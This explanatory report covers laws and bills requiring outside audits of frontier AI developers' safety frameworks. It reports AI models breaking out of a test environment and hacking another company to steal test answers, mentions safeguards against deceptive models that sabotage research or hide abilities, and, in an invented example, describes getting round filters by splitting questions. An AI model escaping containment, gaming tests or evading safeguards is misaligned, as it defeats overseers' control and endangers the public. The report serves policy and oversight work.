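# Mandatory outside audits of AI companies' safety frameworks and their use in enforcing transparency

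## Safety frameworks and the laws that make companies publish them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will determine whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if they could. The largest developers began publishing them voluntarily. California has required these developers to publish them since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Under both laws, a large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework.

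Neither state requires an outside check on the company, which writes the framework, applies it and reports on its own performance. A mandatory outside audit would add an independent examiner who has a legal right to see the company's records, returns at regular intervals and reports the findings. Of the three states with laws of this kind, only Illinois requires such an audit, starting in 2028, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

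### What a framework contains

The state laws use the term "frontier AI framework" and apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harms that build up over many small ones.

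Most of a framework consists of commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the company will do Y before going further." OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Nobody can measure this directly, so OpenAI uses three tests as stand-ins. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with a coding model that February, describes them. The model tries to solve hacking puzzles of professional difficulty in the first test, find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications in the second, and run a multi-step operation inside an emulated network in the third.

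GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was. The company regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is High. The emulated network, for instance, had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack.

A High designation triggers safeguards that include tighter security, barriers to misuse by outside customers, and protections against deceptive behavior by the model when the company uses it heavily for internal research. If a model is designated Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results with company leadership.

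Two further parts of a framework concern the company more than the model. One is the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other is internal governance, meaning who in the company makes these decisions and who ensures that staff carry them out.

### The argument for disclosure

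California turned to disclosure after a more ambitious bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have set up a regulatory regime to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). In June 2025 the experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify." They found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and called for more transparency about how companies design and train models, and for independent assessment of the harms those models might do, according to Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*. The next month Senator Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, rebuilt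 a second bill, SB 53, around the experts' recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

The fullest defense of the approach comes from a group that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought together. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and obliges them to show the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned. (Several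 contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that administers the law.)

Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced, rebuilt or enlarged its cybersecurity tests in five system cards. A statute that had fixed the tests in early 2025 would have been out of date within months.

Disclosure laws also make it harder for companies to abandon safety commitments quietly. A company with a purely voluntary framework could drop an inconvenient commitment without having to explain why. Now a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The added burden on companies is modest, since the major ones already published frameworks. Anthropic suggested a similar law in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Companies would publish a framework, certify their own compliance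 and face civil penalties for material violations after having 30 days to correct them.

The laws have done much more about the first half of the experts' motto than the second. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem."

### What California and New York require

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

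- the national, international and industry standards it draws on
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies once it has assessed a model
- its review of those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how and when it updates the framework
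- the security of unreleased model weights
- its response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- the risks from its own internal use of its models

When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

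Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities.

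New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require are now nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, and California's law doesn't include those words. The other differences mostly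 concern deadlines and enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule if the state office agrees |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
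| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

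The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum penalty for one violation, given in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it. Several violations could add up to more. To collect any penalty, the Attorney General would have to learn that a company had broken its framework and then prove it in court.

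### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI had designated the model as High in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model going rogue by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

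OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards apply only to models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long stretches, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. The company cited proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

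Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company unsure of its own rules should clarify them before a release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

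The argument returned in a more serious form in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. OpenAI did not say whether they had. It said that it was reviewing the incident with external advisors and would publish a technical report. Nolan's article describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI did choose what to promise, but SB 53 has required it to keep that promise since January.

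California did act after the breach. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. So the state's one announced investigation followed OpenAI's own disclosure of an attack on another company. SB 53 did not cover that attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

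### What publication leaves unchecked

Even if a company posts every document required by the two laws on time, a reader cannot tell whether it is managing its risks well, for four reasons.

Both laws list the topics a safety framework must cover but let the company decide what to say about them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that this creates a perverse incentive to promise little, since a developer that does so can hardly be in breach, while one that makes demanding promises exposes itself to penalties. Her clearest example is the clause on third parties, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses them, so using a box-ticking consultant satisfies the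 law as well as using a rigorous evaluator. Because the public can compare companies, some will promise more than they must for the sake of their reputation, but neither statute guarantees this.

A vaguely worded safety framework is harder to breach than a precise one, so it leaves the company safer in court, even if the vagueness was unintentional. The February dispute was about whether one condition in the framework depended on another. The July dispute was about the definition of Critical, which refers to exploits "of all severity levels"; Johnston himself acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack might not meet that definition. When a clause is unclear, the company can say that it complied with the clause as it understood it. If its public statements turn out to be wrong, it can also argue that they were reasonable and made in good faith.

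Redactions are a harder problem, because many are justified. A detailed account of how a model helped with a step toward a biological weapon, for example, would be dangerous to publish. Both laws let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law sets up a routine review of whether the redactions were necessary. Much of the evidence is left out before any redaction, because the transparency report only has to contain summaries.

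Finally, outsiders cannot test what a company says about its internal practice. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process." That may well be true, but checking it would mean reading the proxy test results and the Safety Advisory Group's deliberations, and finding out which safeguards were running on the day of release. The Midas Project could do none of this, so it argued from published benchmarks and the text of the framework. Risks from internal use are even less visible, because the summaries go to the state in confidence. Whistleblowers can reveal some of this information, but only when an employee notices a problem and is willing to report it.

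Outside checks on AI companies include evaluations and audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as OpenAI's emulated network test. An audit independently examines evidence, which can include evaluations, against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. A compliance audit examines whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy audit examines whether the framework and safeguards would reduce the risk enough if the developer followed them perfectly.

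For GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor would have had to decide what the Preparedness Framework required on the day of release, and then check the records to see whether OpenAI had done it. An adequacy auditor would have asked whether a company with no definitive measure of autonomy should switch off safeguards against a deceptive model because it found low autonomy. Schwab considers adequacy arguably the most important thing for an outsider to assess, and the hardest, because no authoritative standard for it exists yet.

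## Laws, bills and pledges that call for outside audits

A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill that September. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, several bills had proposed an audit requirement for AI, but California had not enacted one as of July 2026.

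The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of policymakers, companies and advocates asking for independent assessment. Some want compliance audits, while others want adequacy audits or evaluations.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Kind of outside check | Start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, mid-2025 version (California) | Large developers | Yearly compliance audit | 2030 | Clause dropped before passage |
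| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Yearly compliance audit | January 2028 | Law |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Auditors, with no duty on developers to use them | Audits that a developer chooses to buy | Criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | Law |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Large frontier developers | Compliance and adequacy audit every six months | Within a year of enactment | Discussion draft |
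| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy assessments for the very largest | Within a year of enactment; adequacy assessments depend on licensing | In House committee |
| ASSURE Act, AB 1 (California) | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Evaluators assigned by the state | — | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
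| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Signatories with the most capable models | Outside evaluation of models | August 2025 | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor | Hiring by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary pledge |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that he signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Most of the law follows California's and New York's, including the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The main addition is the audit. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year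 to audit its compliance.

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that left the first chamber, the auditor checks compliance with "this Section," meaning the section on frameworks and disclosure. That section requires a company to follow its framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk. It also limits redactions, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to review them, which neither California nor New York routinely does.

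The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so on this wording the audit would not directly cover them. Levi and colleagues, citing the enrolled text sent to the governor, describe the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with "the Act's obligations." On either reading, the law calls for a compliance audit rather than an adequacy audit, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.

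The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin a year later. An auditor hired in January 2028 would therefore have almost no history of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. This may matter little in practice, since the same companies will by then have spent two years under California's nearly identical rules. The engrossed bill also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and it gives the company 30 days to publish the report after receiving it, so the public might not see a first report until late 2028 or even 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit beforehand to find problems.

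The law's disclosure requirement starts sooner. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. Under the engrossed bill, the agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The list should show, a year ahead, which companies expect to need an auditor, though it would omit any company that wrongly thinks it is exempt.

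### California's system for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a further designation, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks. SB 813 covers AI systems in general, including many unrelated to catastrophic risk. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria.

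SB 813 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, although StateScoop refers to California's "new audit requirements." The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out reading it as a duty to hire an IVO. California has set out to regulate auditors but has left it to others to create demand for them.

Early versions of the bill offered a stronger incentive. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certification as a defense to liability. Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped it. Under the version that went before the Assembly privacy committee in July 2026, a new state commission would instead have written a minimum standard for legal compliance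 and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The committee's analysis describes IVOs as "super-auditors" who would apply the advanced standard. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it.

By September the commission and both tiers of standards had also been removed. Only a clause on evidence remains from the original bargain. Under that clause, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but does not settle the case.

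A frontier developer therefore has little reason to hire a California IVO unless a customer, an insurer or another law gives it one. The Illinois law could do so, but California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins. Unless the California agency works quickly, the first Illinois audits will go to firms without the California designation. The two systems could support each other after that, because SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable and to let companies reuse reports obtained under substantially similar rules.

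### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Illinois legislature had just passed SB 315, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the timing was probably related. It noted that the draft would "dramatically expand" the Illinois idea of an independent audit.

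The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the state laws do. Each developer would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) within a year of enactment and obtain a combined compliance and adequacy audit every six months. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and receive their reports. These requirements would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Since the first year is for preparation, the draft guarantees only about two years of audits.

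The sponsors introduced a smaller bill on July 23. It supplies legislative text for one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the two kinds of audit and assigns them by company size.

This bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly compliance audit by an auditor who would not have to be licensed. The clause copies much of the Illinois wording but limits the audit to the company's compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its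 framework and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act counts spending, which changes who is covered. A company that has spent $3 billion on training and research in three years but earned only $200 million falls below the revenue threshold in Illinois, California and New York, however capable its models are. The bill would require it to have a compliance audit. Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends little on AI could be subject to the Illinois audit but not the federal one. The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its spending, revenue and computing thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

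The adequacy assessments might also start late. A very large developer's duty begins a year after the government first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, whichever is later. This avoids requiring assessments before anyone is available to do them. But while the bill requires licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, it sets no deadline for the first license, so a slow licensing office could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

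OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported outside audits. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's earlier proposal relied on companies certifying their own compliance, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing as airplanes do, and that government should be able to block their release. The California committee's analysis quotes the essay. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have independent evaluators publish reviews of each developer's risk report.

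Congress has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The larger draft was still a draft in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

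### Equivalence and pre-emption

Companies subject to three state laws and perhaps a federal one would like to meet a single set of requirements. Illinois would keep its law in force but accept compliance with suitable federal rules instead. The federal proposals would pre-empt, or override, state law.

Section 17 of the engrossed Illinois bill sets out how acceptance would work. The state's emergency management agency, consulting the Attorney General, would designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet the state's conditions. The federal rules must:

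- require reporting of critical safety incidents that is substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way
- require independent third-party audits, covering both the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and its incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's

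To use this route, a developer would declare its intent to the agency. Illinois would then treat the developer as complying with the state law to the extent that it met the federal rules, and any breach of those rules would also violate the Illinois law. If the federal rules later stopped meeting the conditions, the agency would have to update its guidance.

The audit condition matters most if Congress passes a law like California's, which requires published frameworks but no outside audit. Companies could not use such a law to avoid the Illinois audit. They could not use a voluntary pledge either, because the clause applies only to federal rules that require audits.

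The two federal proposals differ in how well they meet these conditions. The Great American AI Act would require more frequent audits than Illinois does, and its audits would also examine adequacy. But the state agency might reject it because the draft gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, compared with 72 hours in Illinois, though the draft's broader definition of an incident complicates the comparison. The FRONTIER Act adopts the 72-hour deadline, but its yearly compliance audit could still fall short because it checks only the framework, which must describe how a company responds to incidents but need not repeat the law's reporting rules.

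The Illinois law might not survive the Great American AI Act, under which no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The ban would start at enactment and last three years unless Congress extended it. It would not cover laws of general application, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, or rules about what happens after a developer deploys a model. State attorneys general could still use the powers the federal act would give them, including the power to sue under it if they opted in.

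It is unclear how much of the state laws discussed here would survive under these exceptions. A duty to publish a transparency report when releasing a model looks like a rule about deployment, while a duty to control the risks of a model used only in-house looks like a rule about development. A safety framework covers both, and the Illinois audit checks the whole framework, so courts might have to separate the two parts or invalidate the entire audit clause.

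The draft could also leave a period with no audit requirement in force. If Congress enacted it in mid-2027, its ban on state laws would immediately block Illinois's audit requirement, which is due to start in January 2028, but developers would have until mid-2028 to hire their first IVO. The federal audits and the ban would both expire in mid-2030, and Illinois could presumably enforce its law again if it had not repealed it.

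The FRONTIER Act would permanently override state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, and prevent a patchwork of state rules. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) objects that the pre-emption clause has no end date and would permanently restrict the states. This objection is serious for anyone who wants audits to improve with experience, because Illinois tried a mandatory audit first and Congress borrowed from it. But a company that operates nationally can reasonably question the need for several auditors to examine the same framework under slightly different rules.

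### California's new bill

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, AB 1, on December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill would strengthen SB 53 and have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). A yearly audit reviews a past period and ends with a report, but embedded evaluators could see decisions as the company makes them. Their role would be closer to that of the resident examiners whom bank regulators station at large banks.

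AB 1 defines a large developer by spending, as the FRONTIER Act does, but sets a much lower threshold of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not only before release. A companion bill by State Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would require companies to report monthly on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and serving customers. Those reports would be subject to independent verification, giving outside checkers a second subject that is easier to measure.

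Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, sponsor both bills. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would decide whether to sign them. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, if Congress adopted it as written, could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. Requiring an evaluator to watch a company train a model is harder to defend as a rule about deployment than requiring a report to be published on release day.

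### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk." It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta publicly declined to sign that summer.

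Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be acceptably safe. It can also go without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call, and found nobody suitable, provided that it accounts for the added uncertainty. This second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the commitment in the specialized fields where a company might most need outside help.

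The code calls for outside evaluations but not for an audit. The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later.

### The White House accord

The nearest deadline in the table, December 31, 2026, comes from a pledge. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published dates on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards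 for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards must be in place, so an auditor who started work on January 1 might have no agreed standard for the new controls. A year before the Illinois duty begins, the companies could use the exercise as the trial audit that Levi and colleagues recommend, to find out which records an auditor would need and whether they have kept them.

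## What a safety framework is judged against

An auditor needs criteria precise enough for evidence to show that a company has failed to meet them. In a financial audit, the criteria are accounting rules. In a compliance audit of a safety framework, they are the company's own promises and related legal duties. An adequacy audit needs an outside view of how much safety is enough.

### Compliance and adequacy

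Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, work out how a company could commission an outside check on whether it follows its framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework "and the way it is implemented" are adequate for the risks. An adequacy auditor who read only the framework would miss the problem if the plan was good but the team implementing it was understaffed.

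A company can comply with its safety framework and still be dangerous if the framework's promises are too weak. It can also break its framework, perhaps without adding much risk, for example by taking four months to repeat tests it promised to repeat every three.

The two audits also require different work. A compliance auditor mostly reads records and interviews staff to find out whether something happened. An adequacy auditor has to predict whether safeguards would hold against an attacker who has not yet appeared, which takes specialists. Competent auditors examining the same company should usually agree about compliance but may disagree about adequacy.

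Companies that volunteered for outside checks have tended to choose either a check of whether they follow their framework or a check of whether their safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments of twelve companies. Anthropic had promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." OpenAI had promised that outsiders would stress-test its safeguards and validate its security controls, but it had not committed to an audit of whether it followed its framework.

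### The wording of the laws and bills

Compliance is the audit standard in Illinois's engrossed bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly. The auditor must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosure, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior people the power to carry out the rules. The bill's definitions don't cover "substantially" or "material," so auditors will have to decide how large a lapse must be before it counts.

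The bill tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Such standards cover how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports, but not how strong a safeguard against biological weapons has to be.

Under the Illinois section, the company judges the adequacy of its own safeguards. Its framework must describe how it reviews their adequacy when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The auditor can check that the review took place. An auditor who disagreed with the company's conclusion could add a comment, but no required part of the report calls for one.

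The Great American AI Act would also have auditors assess whether a company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks," as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Auditors would have help deciding what "acceptable" means. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, and the same term comes first in the definitions of the FRONTIER Act, the smaller bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the larger draft, the Secretary of Commerce could also set minimum quality standards by rule and update key definitions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

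California came close to writing both kinds of audit into one system. The Assembly committee's analysis sets out in detail the two tiers of standards that SB 813 contained in July 2026. Amendments tied the lower tier, a minimum standard for compliance with state law, to how effectively an AI system operated and to the design of internal controls. The upper tier, an advanced safety standard, would have applied to systems that went substantially beyond the legal minimum, followed emerging best practice and achieved "demonstrable outcomes." Its criteria had to be objective and clearly defined, and had to cover:

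- the system's safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness
- the risks that the developer could reasonably foresee, including from misuse
- the adequacy of the measures to prevent, reduce and respond to those risks
- whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the system's purpose, the people it affected, and how likely and how severe the harms were
- whether the system needed continued monitoring or a later reassessment
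- whether the company had adopted suitable internal safety standards and followed them

The third and fourth items concern adequacy. The upper tier was voluntary and went beyond the legal minimum, so a system could fail it and still be lawful. The federal draft would give adequacy more weight by making the assessment itself compulsory.

The enacted law contains neither tier. Its text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law, which is close to the old lower tier. The law leaves anything more ambitious to the auditors. An organization seeking the state's designation must submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state agency decides whether it qualifies. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess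 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the agency must also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises in its framework to apply "appropriate safeguards" before it releases any model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. In March, Larkfield's tests show that a new model has reached this level, because it can guide a biology graduate through several steps that normally require a specialist. Larkfield trains the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and adds a filter that blocks conversations containing certain terms. The head of safety signs a memo stating that these safeguards are appropriate. The company publishes a summary of its tests and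 releases the model in April.

A compliance auditor arrives the next January. The test results are dated before the release, the right person signed the memo, and server logs show that the filter was running from the first day. Larkfield promised to apply safeguards it considered appropriate and did so, so the auditor reports that the company has substantially complied.

An adequacy auditor brings in biologists and specialists in defeating safeguards. Within two days they obtain most of the blocked information by splitting the task into questions that look harmless on their own. They also find that the filter doesn't cover business customers, who can remove the model's refusals by retraining it on their own data. This auditor concludes that the safeguards would not stop a determined person with modest skills. Both auditors examined the same company and release, and neither made a mistake.

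A stricter compliance auditor might refuse to pass Larkfield because nobody can tell what "appropriate" requires. Homewood and colleagues anticipate that reviewers may need a lot of time to turn a loose commitment into something they can check, or may have to report that they cannot determine compliance. Reporting that would be more honest than a pass, but the public still wouldn't learn that the filter fails.

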